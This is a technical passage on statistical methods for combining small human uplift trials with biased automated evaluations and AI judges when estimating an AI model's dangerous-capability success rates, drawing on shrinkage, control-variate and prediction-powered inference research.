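This weight closely resembles the best weight for a single rate, V_h/(V_h + V_a + b²). On average, the sum of the squared gaps over all the tasks equals the sum of that formula's denominators. The analyst can therefore use the sum of the squared gaps in place of the unknown biases, without estimating the bias of each task.

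With equal variances, this weight is KV_h/S instead of (K − 2)V_h/S. It is slightly too large because the calculation treats w as fixed, although w depends on the data. As the previous section showed, a weight of cV_h/S lowers the expected loss if c is less than 2(K − 2). When c equals K, this requires K to be greater than four. At K = 4, the uncapped estimator has the same expected loss as the trial results without shrinkage. Rosenman and colleagues also give a correction that reduces the weight to (K − 2)V_h/S when the variances are equal.

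For the general case, they multiply each squared error by an importance weight d_i and prove that the common-weight estimator dominates the trial results if

4 × (largest d_iV_i) ≤ Σd_iV_i

No single result may contribute more than a quarter of the weighted variance, so there must be at least four results. If one task has only ten attempts and the rest have 40, its variance is about four times that of each other task, and the condition requires at least twelve of the 40-attempt tasks. An evaluator who cares mainly about one alarming task would give it a large d_i and could easily break the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so shrinkage may still help when it is broken, but the guarantee no longer holds.

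A second estimator moves each result toward the large study in proportion to the result's variance, so noisier results move further, but its guarantee is harder to obtain. With equal importance weights, four times the largest squared variance must not exceed the sum of the squared variances. To meet this condition, the task with ten attempts would need 48 larger tasks beside it. Rosenman and Miratrix (2022), in *Designing Experiments Toward Shrinkage Estimation*, still prefer this estimator because it usually did better in their analyses of real data. They also report that, with the cap, it routinely beat the trial alone in simulations even when the condition failed.

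### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that the trial estimates are independent and normally distributed, with known variances. Rosenman and colleagues justify normality by the size of the groups, since averages over many people are roughly normal. Success rates based on 40 attempts are less close to normal, particularly when successes are rare.

The errors in a human trial may not be independent if the same people attempt several tasks. An unusually able set of participants would raise all the results together, so the K errors would contain fewer than K independent pieces of information. If we extend the risk calculation above to this case, the sufficient condition for the common weight fails for ten equally noisy tasks once the correlation between the errors on any two tasks exceeds one sixth. Giving each task to different participants would avoid the problem but require more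 people.

In practice, analysts estimate the variances. Chen and colleagues proved that one of their estimators still dominates with an estimated variance, provided there are at least five coefficients and ten degrees of freedom for error. Rosenman and colleagues warn that if a treatment's effect varies among people within a group, the usual formula tends to overstate the variance, and the common-weight estimator then shrinks too far toward the biased study.

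They also assume that the treatment has the same average effect within each group in both studies. They make this assumption for mathematical convenience and doubt that it holds exactly in practice. A novice using a model and the model working alone have different success rates even if every measurement is perfect. If the goal is to estimate the success rate in the human trial, this difference becomes part of the proxy's bias. It reduces the gain from shrinkage, but the guarantee still holds.

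A gap between the two studies doesn't show where the bias comes from. *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* (Lin, Tarp and Evans, 2024) reviews methods for adding observational data, where treatment was not randomised, to a trial. It notes that a large discrepancy with the trial could mean either that the people in the two studies were not comparable or that the people who took the treatment in the observational study already differed from those who did not. Similarly, an automated score could exceed the trial result because the grader is lenient or because novices fail to use what the model tells them. Shrinkage treats both as bias, but a developer could fix the grader.

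### Simulated trials with 6 and 20 groups

Rosenman and colleagues simulated a randomised trial with 1,000 participants and an observational study with 10,000. The treatment effect varied between 6 groups in some simulations and 20 in others. In the observational study, the characteristics that made people more likely to take the treatment also affected their outcomes, and the analyst could not measure one of them. The team ran 500 simulations for each setting, first using the raw observational results and then adjusting them for the measured characteristics.

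The table shows their approximate results when both studies drew on the same population. The last column, which follows from the error ratio in the third, is the reduction available to someone who knew the best common weight.

| Groups | Observational results | Their error relative to the trial's | Reduction from shrinkage | Best possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Raw | 50 times | 1% | 2% |
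| 20 | Raw | 15 times | 5% | 6% |
| 6 | Adjusted | 1.4 times | 25% | 42% |
| 20 | Adjusted | About equal | 40% | 50% |

Reducing the bias mattered much more than the choice of shrinkage method. With the raw results, even knowing the best weight exactly would have helped very little. Having more groups also helped, because it brought the estimated weight closer to the best one. The second of the 2005 estimators, which moves precise results furthest, was the only one that did clearly worse than the others, as in the foresters' own simulations. All the methods fell somewhat further short of the best possible result when the two studies drew on different populations.

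These simulations had the unmeasured bias that shrinkage is supposed to withstand, but their groups were fairly large. Each of 6 equal groups would have about 167 trial participants, more than the largest public laboratory trial of AI assistance had in total.

Rosenman and colleagues also propose checking the weight, which otherwise comes entirely from the data, against outside judgment before anyone relies on the result. The analyst works out how much hidden bias the chosen weight implies and asks whether that amount is plausible. In the single-rate example, a weight of 0.55 is best if the bias is 5 points. An evaluator who thinks the automated runs could easily be off by 15 points has reason to give them less weight or ignore them.

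A developer could plan the human trial with shrinkage in mind, for example by assigning most participants to tasks where the automated evidence is weak. Rosenman and Miratrix recommend limits on such plans so that the trial remains usable on its own. In their extreme example, researchers recruit no treated or no untreated participants in some group because they expect the observational study to fill the gap, and then learn that the study's data were fraudulent. A developer who skipped a task in the human trial would have a similar problem if the automated test questions for that task turned out to have leaked into the model's training data.

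### Double shrinkage and the Women's Health Initiative

The Women's Health Initiative, a large American study that began in 1991, measured how hormone therapy affects women after menopause. Its trial randomly assigned 16,608 women to estrogen plus progestin or to a placebo. Its observational part included 53,054 comparable women, about a third of whom took the hormones. The trial was large enough that statisticians can draw small samples from it, combine them with the observational data, and check the resulting estimates against the full trial's result.

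In *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates*, Rosenman, Dominici and Miratrix (2023) applied this kind of shrinkage to coronary heart disease. They drew 1,000 random samples from each part of the study and divided the women into 2 to 30 subgroups by age, history of cardiovascular disease and a clinically irrelevant measure of solar radiation.

Their new method shrinks twice. It assumes that the biases vary around zero with variance γ² (gamma squared) and that the true effects vary around zero with variance η² (eta squared). The first step combines the two results for each subgroup, with a weight on the observational result of

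V_h/(V_h + V_a + γ²)

The second step multiplies the combined result by η²/(η² + v), where v is the variance of the error remaining after the first step. The noisier the combined result, the more this shrinks it toward zero. Both γ² and η² are estimated from the data, much as τ² was for the batting averages.

The table shows total error as a percentage of the trial-only error for three of the seven ways of dividing the women. "Common weight" is the capped version of the 2020 estimator, and the double-shrinkage figures come from the version fitted by maximum likelihood.

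| Trial sample | Subgroups | Observational study alone | Precision weighting | Common weight | Double shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 23% | 20% | 28% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 42% | 36% | 39% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 51% | 46% | 51% | 20% |
| 8,000 | 5 | 173% | 90% | 77% | 27% |
| 8,000 | 6 | 233% | 102% | 87% | 64% |
| 8,000 | 30 | 157% | 67% | 78% | 39% |

With a trial of 1,000 women, using the observational results alone was better than using the trial, and precision weighting was better than the common weight. The researchers had already adjusted the observational results for measured differences, and the remaining bias was small compared with the noise in the trial. The same bias mattered more with 8,000 women. Across the seven divisions, precision weighting's errors were 49 to 102 percent of the trial's, compared with 62 to 87 percent for the common weight. Precision weighting's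 error can grow without limit as the bias grows, but the bias here was modest throughout. An evaluator with good reason to think a proxy's bias is small might therefore reasonably prefer precision weighting, but the Women's Health Initiative results are not evidence that automated AI evaluations are that accurate.

Double shrinkage did better than the common weight in all seven divisions at both sample sizes, though this evidence comes from simulations rather than a proof of dominance. Much of its advantage comes from pulling estimates toward zero, which is reasonable for hormone therapy because the effect on heart disease in a typical subgroup is small. For dangerous capabilities, zero means nobody succeeds or the model provides no uplift, so pulling estimates toward it makes a false all-clear more likely. Rosenman and colleagues mention shrinking toward another fixed point as a possible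 extension. An evaluator could use a rate from earlier trials, but would have to justify that choice.

### Intervals that are right on average

A release decision also needs a margin of error. An ordinary 95 percent interval contains the true value in 95 percent of repeated trials, whatever that value is. According to Rosenman and colleagues, earlier theoretical work indicates that no method can keep this guarantee and give shorter intervals than the trial alone if the size of the bias is unknown. Shrinkage can still lower the expected total error, even with no limit on the bias.

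Rosenman and colleagues therefore aim for a weaker property called empirical Bayes coverage. The intervals must contain the true effects at least 95 percent of the time, averaged across subgroups, but coverage for an individual subgroup may be lower. They centre each interval on the double-shrinkage estimate and make it wide enough to keep average coverage at 95 percent even under the least favourable pattern of effects and biases consistent with γ² and η².

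In the samples of 1,000 women, average coverage was between 98 and 100 percent, and the intervals were roughly 15 to 50 percent shorter than those from the trial alone. With 8,000 women, the intervals shortened by similar amounts, but coverage was poor in some subgroups. With 15 subgroups, the lowest coverage in any subgroup was between 71 and 85 percent, depending on the version of the method. With 30, it was between 9 and 48 percent. The 9 percent came from maximum likelihood, which had the lowest total error in several of the other divisions.

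Such a failure barely lowers average coverage. If 29 of 30 intervals always contain the truth and the other does so 9 percent of the time, the average is still 97 percent. An ordinary 95 percent interval centred two standard errors from the truth contains it only 48 percent of the time. Shrinkage can move the centre too far in subgroups with an unusually large true effect or proxy bias. Among dangerous-capability tasks, one with an exceptionally high human success rate is therefore among the most likely to get an interval that is too low. An evaluator who uses such intervals to summarise many tasks can still report the wider trial-only interval for any task that could decide a release.

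## One rate and one proxy of unknown bias

The guarantees for shrinkage toward a biased study apply to total loss over several rates, but many release decisions depend on only one rate. A developer may run one human trial on one task, count six successes in 40 attempts, and have one automated success rate for comparison. No method of combining the two figures lowers the expected error for every possible bias. The available methods lower it when the bias is small and raise it when the bias is moderate, by amounts that vary between methods.

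### Why the guarantee disappears

Suppose someone proposes a new estimator of the true rate p that uses only h, which has a normal error with variance V_h. Write β for the new estimator's bias, which may depend on p, and β′ for the rate at which that bias changes as p increases. By the Cramér–Rao inequality, a standard lower limit on the variance of an estimator, its mean squared error is at least

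V_h(1 + β′)² + β²

If the new estimator is never worse than h, this cannot exceed V_h for any p. The first term therefore requires β′ to be zero or negative, so the bias never rises as p increases. The second requires the bias to stay within one standard error of zero. A bounded function that never rises must flatten out at both ends. Where it is flat, the first term equals V_h, so any bias would push the total above V_h. The bias is therefore zero at both ends and, because it never rises, everywhere in between. The new estimator's error is then at least V_h for every p, so the estimator cannot dominate h.

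Adding a proxy whose bias could take any value can't produce an estimator that dominates h. Suppose the proxy's long-run mean is 0.20. That mean is compatible with every value of p, so the automated result is a random number whose distribution doesn't depend on p. Averaging a combined estimate over this random number gives an estimator that uses h alone and has no larger error. No estimator that uses h alone dominates h, so the combined estimate doesn't either.

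The obvious remedy is to estimate the bias and remove it. But if the two samples are independent,

Var(a − h) = V_a + V_h

so, as Oberst and colleagues point out, the bias is at least as hard to estimate as the rate itself. Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, show what happens to an analyst who tries anyway. Subtracting the estimated bias from the proxy gives a − (a − h), which is h again. The proxy can help only if the analyst adds something to the data, such as a limit on the bias or a preference for small biases over large ones.

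### The performance curve

Every method does worse than the human-only estimate at some level of bias, so Oberst and colleagues plot a performance curve for each one. The curve shows the method's mean squared error, divided by that of the human-only estimate, against the bias. Its lowest and highest points show the most the method can reduce or increase the error. The curve crosses 1 at the bias threshold, beyond which the developer would do better to ignore the proxy.

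They use a simple plug-in estimator as a reference. It takes the best weight for a known bias and replaces the unknown b² with the squared gap between the two results:

w = V_h / ((a − h)² + V_h + V_a)

The squared gap contains sampling noise as well as bias, so the denominator counts that noise twice and the weight on the proxy is usually too small. When the proxy has no bias and almost no noise, the best weight is close to 1 and removes nearly all the error, while the plug-in weight removes only about half.

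In return, the possible loss is limited. The estimate moves away from h by w times the gap. If V_a is negligible, this movement peaks at half a standard error of the human trial, when the gap equals one standard error. Beyond that point, the weight falls faster than the gap grows. The root mean squared error therefore cannot exceed 1.5 standard errors, so the mean squared error is at most 2.25V_h for any bias. For the trial of 40 attempts, the automated runs could move the estimate by at most 2.8 percentage points.

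In one of their simulations, each source had 1,000 observations with a variance of 1, so each estimate had a standard error of 0.032. The plug-in estimator beat the unbiased estimate until the bias reached about 0.06, or 2/√n, where n is the number of observations per source. For most of the methods they tried, the worst losses came at biases between 0.10 and 0.15, or 3/√n to 5/√n. A bias of that size adds substantial error but is still hard to distinguish from chance. When the bias is much larger, the gap between the two sources is obvious, so the plug-in estimator gives the biased source almost no weight and performs the same as the unbiased estimate.

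The same example shows why methods for many rates do not carry over to one. With a single rate, the common weight that Rosenman and colleagues proposed in 2020 becomes V_h/(a − h)². Without the cap at 1, the estimate using this weight did not improve on the unbiased estimate at any level of proxy bias.

### Tests, thresholds and adaptive weights

Many analysts would test whether the two results differ significantly, then use the trial alone if they do and pool the results if they do not. This method is called test-then-pool, or pretesting.

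Chen, Zhang and Ye use soft thresholding instead. They move the estimated bias, a − h, toward zero by λ standard errors, or set it to zero if it is smaller than λ standard errors, and subtract the result from the proxy. If the proxy has almost no sampling noise, the developer adopts the automated rate when it lies within λ standard errors of the human rate, and otherwise moves the human rate λ standard errors toward it. Efron and Morris similarly limited how far a batting average could move. Unlike the other methods, soft thresholding always uses the proxy, so even a huge bias shifts the estimate by λ standard errors.

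In 2021, Cheng and Cai proposed a third approach, which multiplies the squared gap in the plug-in weight by n^(−β), where the analyst chooses β. With 1,000 observations and a β of 0.25, this reduces the squared gap to less than a fifth of its original value. The method therefore borrows more from the proxy, which increases both the possible gain and the possible loss.

The table compares four methods and simple pooling when the proxy has negligible sampling noise, which is nearly true of the 2,000 automated runs. It gives errors as percentages of the human-only error and bias in standard errors of the human trial, each equal to 5.6 percentage points in the example. The test uses the 5 percent significance level, and λ is 0.71, which keeps the error from exceeding 150 percent of the human-only error.

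| Bias in standard errors | Pooling | Plug-in weight | Test-then-pool | Soft thresholding | Fixed weight of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 47% | 28% | 28% | 64% |
| 1 | 100% | 78% | 126% | 70% | 68% |
| 2 | 400% | 118% | 244% | 128% | 80% |
| 3 | 900% | 124% | 195% | 148% | 100% |
| 5 | 2,500% | 112% | 102% | 150% | 164% |

Test-then-pool does badly when the bias is moderate because a small trial makes a weak test. If the bias is two standard errors, the test misses it almost half the time, and the developer then reports the automated rate with its full bias of 11 points. Soft thresholding gains as much as test-then-pool when there is no bias and avoids the worst of this loss.

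Oberst and colleagues ran a wider comparison over several hundred combinations of sample size, variance and correlation. The plug-in estimator had the highest bias threshold in every combination, and no alternative ever beat it in both the best case and the worst case. Soft thresholding, with a larger λ than in the table, always did better than the plug-in estimator in the best case and worse in the worst case.

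### Fixing the weight in advance

A developer can also choose the weight before seeing any results. Rearranging the earlier formula for the combined error shows that the estimate then beats the human trial alone when

b² < V_h(2 − w)/w − V_a

*Optimal Model Averaging* (Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues, 2021) proves the same condition in its earlier form, as a limit of twice the best weight. The paper studies hospitals and phone users who combine a model trained on their own data with one trained on everyone's, but the result requires only finite means and variances. It applies to success counts because it does not depend on normal errors.

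The table shows how much bias different weights tolerate in the example of 40 attempts and 2,000 runs.

| Weight on the proxy | Error if the bias is zero | Largest bias at which the proxy helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 64% | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.06 |

A weight of 0.2 on the automated rate reduces the error as long as the bias is below about three standard errors. The reduction is at most 36 percent, but a developer who is confident that the automated rate is within 17 points of the human one can count on some improvement.

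For a fixed weight on the proxy, the largest bias at which shrinkage still helps gets smaller as the human trial grows. In one of Grimberg and colleagues' examples, the bias is half the standard deviation of a single observation, and the proxy has no sampling noise. A weight of 0.2 on the proxy cuts the error by 16 percent with 20 human observations but raises it by 64 percent with 100. A laboratory that uses a standard weight would therefore need to lower it for larger trials.

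Fixed weights also don't protect against a bias larger than the developer expected. If the automated runs always succeed and the true human rate is 0.15, putting a weight of 0.2 on the automated result gives an average estimate of 0.32 and nearly ten times the human-only error. This is a realistic risk when models answer almost every question on a benchmark correctly.

### Where a limit on the bias could come from

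Because both rates must lie between 0 and 1, an automated rate of 0.20 can overstate the human rate by at most 0.20 but understate it by as much as 0.80. The lower the automated rate, the more it could understate the human rate, and this is the error that leads evaluators to wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

Knowing the direction of the bias would help even more than knowing its size. If automated runs never understated the human rate, and had negligible sampling noise, any human result above the automated rate would be too high. Lowering it to the automated rate would always bring it closer to the truth, which would guarantee an improvement even for a single rate. The evidence does not support that assumption. Models working alone often outscored novices in the 2026 biology tests, but the assumption requires that they never do worse, and agents can fail because of trivial problems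 that a person would quickly fix.

An evaluator can also work out how large a bias each possible cause would produce. Oberst and colleagues did this with a simulation based on SPRINT, a trial of two blood-pressure targets in patients at high cardiovascular risk. Their simulated trial had 9,361 patients, as the original did, and their simulated observational study had 100,000. In the observational study, patients with a history of kidney disease were more likely to receive the intensive treatment, and the analyst could not see that history. The plug-in estimator beat the trial alone when kidney disease raised the odds of intensive treatment by a factor of less than about 2.7. Above that, the two performed about equally. Doctors can judge whether such a factor is plausible more easily than whether a bias in percentage points is.

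In an AI evaluation, leaked test questions might cause the bias. Suppose a model always succeeds at leaked tasks and succeeds at the others 15 percent of the time, the same as the human rate. If one task in five has leaked, the bias is 17 points, which is all the bias that a weight of 0.2 can tolerate. A developer who has checked for leaks may be able to rule out that much leakage. The same calculation works for a lenient grader or a faulty tool, but the separate biases may add up.

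The trial's own data put only a loose limit on the proxy's bias, because the gap between the trial and proxy rates is noisy. The fixed-weight result also requires a weight chosen in advance, so it would not hold if a developer chose the weight after seeing that gap.

When nobody can defend a limit on the bias, Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026), in *Introducing the b-value*, suggest reporting how large the bias would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the human rate is 0.15, the automated rate is 0.20, and the question is whether the true rate exceeds 0.10. The human trial cannot settle this, because its interval runs from 0.04 to 0.26. Precision weighting gives 0.199, and its interval stays above 0.10 if the bias is less than about 9 percentage points. Lin, Bickel and Ding would divide those 9 points by the standard error of the human trial and report a b-value of about 1.5. They recommend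 basing the calculation on soft thresholding instead, because the error of precision weighting has no limit and pretesting has a higher worst-case error.

### Preparing for the worst bias

A minimax estimator has the smallest worst-case error over the biases the analyst considers possible. Chen, Zhang and Ye show that if the bias is at most B in either direction, a simple rule comes within a constant factor of the minimax error. The analyst pools the two sources if B is less than the trial's standard error, and otherwise uses the trial alone. For the trial of 40 attempts, the threshold is 5.6 points.

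The constant factor matters in small trials. If B is exactly 5.6 points, pooling the data and ignoring the proxy each have a worst-case error of about V_h, while giving the proxy a weight of one half roughly halves that error. The simple rule is a good guide to when automated runs could replace a human trial, but not to how much weight they should get near the dividing line.

They also prove that soft thresholding nearly matches this rule without knowing B, apart from a factor that grows slowly with the sample size. Oberst and colleagues object that such results obscure increases in error that matter in practice. They set λ to half the square root of log n, as Chen, Zhang and Ye did in their simulations. With 40 attempts and a nearly noise-free proxy, λ is 0.96, and a large bias would almost double the error.

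Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, calculate exactly how much not knowing B increases worst-case error. For each B, they divide an estimator's worst-case error by the lowest achievable when B is known. Their adaptive estimator minimizes the largest of these ratios. It has no simple formula, but soft thresholding with a suitable λ performs almost as well.

Their main example is the effect of an additional newspaper on voter turnout in American counties. One method, which they treat as unbiased, gives an increase of 0.43 percentage points with a standard error of 0.14. An older method gives 0.26 with a standard error of 0.09, but it may be biased if newspapers had different effects in different places and years. The gap is not statistically significant, so pretesting would select the more precise method and give 0.24 after a small adjustment. Soft thresholding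 and the adaptive estimator both give 0.36. In the worst case, pretesting has 87 percent more error than the unbiased method, compared with 39 percent for the adaptive estimator and 25 percent for soft thresholding. If the older method has no bias, both new estimators have about 40 percent less error than the unbiased method.

This example is more favorable than most AI evaluations because its two methods have similar precision. When the proxy is far more precise, someone who knew that the bias was zero could remove nearly all the error, so the adaptive estimator has to rely heavily on the proxy to do almost as well. Armstrong and colleagues' approximate formula gives a best λ of about 1.3 for 40 human attempts and 2,000 automated runs. With that λ, a large bias would raise the error to 2.75 times that of the human trial alone. For such cases they suggest first limiting the worst-case error,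 for example to 50 percent above the unbiased estimate's. That limit requires a λ of about 0.7, which still removes about 70 percent of the error if there is no bias.

They see adaptive estimates partly as a way for people with different beliefs about the bias to agree on one figure. A developer who trusts its automated runs and an outside evaluator who doesn't might both accept an estimate that is nearly as good as the one each would have chosen. But when the proxy is very precise, no estimate is nearly as good as both of their choices, and the two have to argue about the bias itself.

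As when estimating many rates, none of these methods safely shortens the margin of error. Chen, Zhang and Ye prove that the length of a valid confidence interval depends on the largest bias the analyst must allow for, even if the actual bias is tiny. In the newspaper example, using a pretest to choose between two ordinary 95 percent intervals lowers coverage to 67 percent in the worst case. An interval as wide as the unbiased method's but centred on the soft-thresholding estimate has coverage between 93 and 98 percent, depending on the bias.

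### Borrowing from an archive of past experiments

A developer who has run many human trials could use them as proxies for the next one. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (Zhang, Ham and Jasin, 2026) studies the same idea for companies such as Booking.com, which keeps a searchable archive of its tests of product changes. The company wants to estimate one new effect. Each past experiment has its own bias, the difference between the effect it measured and the new one.

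If the analyst knew every bias, more experiments would almost always help, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. In practice, the analyst has to estimate them, and two features of the archive determine the result. The average bias, e, measures whether past effects are generally higher or lower than the new one. The dispersion, δ, is the variance of the biases.

Zhang, Ham and Jasin propose three estimators. Their general plug-in estimator splits every experiment's data into two parts. It uses the first part to estimate each bias and choose a separate weight for each experiment, and it applies those weights to the second part. With a very large archive, the mean squared error approaches

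(v/(δ + v))²e² + (δ/(δ + v))²V_pilot

where V_pilot is the variance of the new result in the first part of its data, and v measures the noise in the first part of the archive.

If the past biases are all alike, δ is zero, the estimate is in effect the archive's average, and its error is e². If they differ widely, the weights can combine past experiments to match almost any number, so they match the noisy first part of the new data. The error then approaches V_pilot, and the archive adds nothing. The error is lowest at an intermediate δ of e²v/V_pilot, because some variety in the archive helps to cancel an average bias but too much makes the estimator fit noise.

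The pooled plug-in estimator avoids this overfitting by using one average bias for the whole archive, so it weights past experiments by their precision alone. With a large archive, δ no longer affects the error, and the problem becomes one of a single proxy with unknown bias e. The third estimator, which doesn't split the data, pools all the observations if the archive's average does not differ significantly from the new result, and otherwise uses the new result alone. It is therefore another form of test-then-pool.

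Their simulations used a new experiment with 100 observations and a standard error of 0.8, and up to 80 past experiments with 100 to 150 observations each. The table applies their large-archive formulas to the same four settings. It gives each error as an approximate percentage of the error without borrowing.

| Average bias e | Dispersion δ | General plug-in | Pooled plug-in | Pooling after a test |
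|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 3% | 30% | 47% |
| 0.15 | 12 | 97% | 30% | 47% |
| 5 | 2 | 820% | 450% | 100% |
| 5 | 36 | 120% | 450% | 100% |

The simulations with limited archives produced the same broad pattern. The general estimator did best when both the average bias and the dispersion were small, and the pooled estimator outperformed it when only the average bias was small. When the average bias was large, both plug-in estimators were much worse than not borrowing, and the test prevented nearly all of this increase in error. Results stabilized with about 20 past experiments when the dispersion was small, but more slowly when it was large.

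Splitting the data accounts for much of the pooled estimator's loss. In the simulations, only 20 of the 100 new observations remained for the final estimate. A human trial with 40 attempts is probably too small to give up that share of its data.

The four settings also leave out the most difficult biases. An average bias of 0.15 is about a fifth of a standard error, which hardly matters, and one of 5 is more than six standard errors, which is easy to detect. With an average bias of 1.6, or two standard errors, pooling after their test at the 10 percent level would have about twice the error of not borrowing. Their advice to prefer the test when the average bias is large is therefore sound only if the trial can detect that bias.

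### What trials of earlier models would need to share with the new one

For dangerous capabilities, the archive would consist of human trials of earlier models. These trials would need to use the same task, similar participants, and the same time limit and scoring as the new trial. Otherwise their biases would reflect differences between the trials as well as between the models.

Even with identical trials, the new model must not be systematically better than the old ones, and this is the hardest condition to meet. Zhang, Ham and Jasin note that most experiments at Google and Bing have effects close to zero because the products are already well optimised, so past results are a natural guide to new ones. AI models have been improving quickly, so earlier trials are likely to understate what people can do with the newest model. Shrinking toward those trials would lower the estimate when a developer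 most needs to see an increase.

An analyst could try to correct for the trend by subtracting an expected improvement, but then the estimate would depend on a forecast of the capability the new trial is supposed to measure.

The formulas also assume that an experiment's bias is unrelated to its precision or sample size. Zhang, Ham and Jasin warn that older experiments may be larger and also more biased, because conditions have since changed. The archive of AI trials already has this problem. Its largest laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, so weighting by sample size would give the most influence to some of the most outdated results. The archive also has far fewer than the 20 experiments needed in the easiest case of their simulations.

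Control groups are a better candidate for borrowing. Their members have only the internet, so their success rate does not depend directly on which model the developer is testing. Oberst and colleagues mention a similar practice in medicine, where researchers add untreated patients from other sources to a drug trial. If the two groups in an uplift trial are the same size and have similar success rates, the control group contributes about half the variance of the difference between those rates. Knowing the control group's rate exactly would therefore reduce that variance about as much as doubling the size of the trial. But search engines and other public tools now include AI features that change from year to year, so an old control group may also understate what people can do without the new model, which would make the model's uplift look larger than it is.

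## Automated judges checked against human labels

A developer who knows nothing about the proxy's bias cannot count on it to improve an estimate of a single rate. The proxy is more useful when the automated and human scores cover the same items. An AI judge is a language model that reads an output and marks it as a success or a failure, and it can mark thousands of transcripts cheaply. If experts also mark a random sample of those transcripts, the developer can estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct its average. This works however biased the judge is. The number of expert labels saved depends on how closely the judge's marks match the experts' on individual transcripts, and so far the saving has usually been modest.

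### Subtracting the judge's error

Suppose experts mark n transcripts, and the judge marks those and N others of the same kind. The simplest corrected estimate is

(judge's average on the N others) + (average of expert mark minus judge mark on the n shared transcripts)

The second term removes the judge's bias on average, whatever its size. Because the two terms come from different transcripts, their variances add:

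(variance of judge marks)/N + (variance of the expert-judge difference)/n

With enough judge marks the first part almost vanishes, and the error depends on how much the two marks differ on the same transcript.

In the earlier example of a paired proxy, experts passed six of 40 transcripts, and the judge passed the same six plus two more, so its pass rate was 0.05 too high. If the judge then passes 18 percent of 2,000 further transcripts, the corrected estimate is 0.18 − 0.05, or 0.13. If the judge's errors on the 40 transcripts are typical, the variance of this estimate is about 40 percent of the variance of an estimate from the expert marks alone.

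A judge whose marks have little to do with the experts' would make this estimate worse than the expert marks alone. A multiplier, c, prevents that. With h as the experts' success rate on the shared transcripts, the tuned estimate is

h + c × (judge's average on the N others − judge's average on the n shared)

Setting c to 0 gives the human-only estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the simple correction. Any fixed c leaves the estimate unbiased, because the two judge averages have the same long-run mean. The variance is lowest at

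c = N/(n + N) × (covariance of expert and judge marks)/(variance of judge marks)

and its value there is

V_h × (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N))

where ρ is the correlation between the two marks. With unlimited judge marks, the correction therefore removes a fraction ρ² of the human-only error. In the example ρ² is 0.71 and the best c is 0.74. The error falls to 31 percent of the human-only figure, so the 40 expert marks are worth about 130.

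The benefit of adding a judge grows slowly at first as its correlation with the experts rises. A correlation of 0.5 makes each expert rating as informative as 1.33 ratings without a judge, a correlation of 0.71 makes it as informative as two, and a correlation of 0.9 makes it as informative as about five. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the same relationship to plan studies. If a study would need 200 expert ratings without a judge, and the squared correlation (ρ²) is 0.7, then 2,000 judge ratings reduce the requirement to 65. No number of judge ratings can reduce it below 60, which is 200 × (1 − ρ²).

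Experts must rate a random sample of transcripts, or at least one drawn with known probabilities. If they read only the transcripts that look alarming, the judge's errors on those may differ from its errors elsewhere. An analyst who has set the probabilities can correct for them by weighting, so experts can concentrate on topics where the judge is unreliable. Kim finds that the extra saving is at most about 13 percent of the expert ratings, even with splits such as a ρ² of 0.8 for one half of the material and 0.1 for the other. The calculation also needs a value of ρ² from a pilot study, and if the pilot overstates it, the main study will be too small.

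### Why shared items make a guaranteed gain possible

The impossibility result for a single rate assumed that the automated result carries no information about the sampling error in h. This holds when the human and automated scores come from separate samples, but not when they cover the same transcripts, because an unrepresentative sample then affects both.

In the example, the judge passed 20 percent of the transcripts it shared with the experts but only 18 percent of the others. This suggests that the experts' sample contained slightly more successes than usual, so the tuned estimate is lower than the experts' figure. The inference holds even if the judge is very lenient, because leniency raises both pass rates equally. An unpaired proxy can't be used to detect this kind of imbalance in the experts' sample.

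The analyst has to estimate c from the shared transcripts, which adds some variance. With normal errors and unlimited judge marks, the variance is multiplied by (n − 2)/(n − 3). With 40 transcripts, that is an increase of just under 3 percent, so the correction helps if the correlation is above about 0.16, and a useless judge raises the variance by only that 3 percent.

### Early results with text-overlap scores

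Researchers who run simulations have long used easily obtained, correlated measurements in this way and call them control variates. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) applied the idea to evaluating systems that summarise news or answer questions. They combined 10,000 human judgments with automatic scores such as ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference text's wording an answer repeats. This reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7 to 13 percent.

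The automatic scores were part of the problem. For one question-answering system, the correlation between ROUGE and human judgment was 0.31, so ρ² was below 0.1. More than half of the distinct answers in the data were correct but had a ROUGE score below 0.5, usually because they used different words from the reference.

The other part was disagreement among the human annotators. If g is the variance of this disagreement divided by the variance in true quality, each human judgment is worth

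(1 + g)/(1 − ρ² + g)

judgments without the automatic score. For ratings of a summary's overall quality, g was 1, which means that even a perfect automatic score would only have halved the number of ratings. Chaganty and colleagues reduced g to 0.36 by asking annotators to edit each summary until it was acceptable and counting the edits. This raised the price from about $0.15 to $0.40 per summary. Experts who mark plans for a dangerous biology task may disagree too, and a better judge would not remove that noise.

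Chaganty and colleagues also proved that no unbiased method using the same automatic score has a lower worst-case variance. Since 2023 the approach has been better known as prediction-powered inference, and modern AI judges have replaced ROUGE. These judges correlate better with human marks, but the formula for the reduction in human labelling is the same.

### The factor-of-two limit

Developers most need to save on expert marking when they evaluate their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that the saving is then small. If marks are pass-or-fail, and the judge agrees with the experts at least 50 percent of the time but no more often than the tested model succeeds, then ρ² is at most one half. Adding the judge therefore helps no more than doubling the number of expert marks would,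 however many transcripts the judge reads. The proof covers every unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box.

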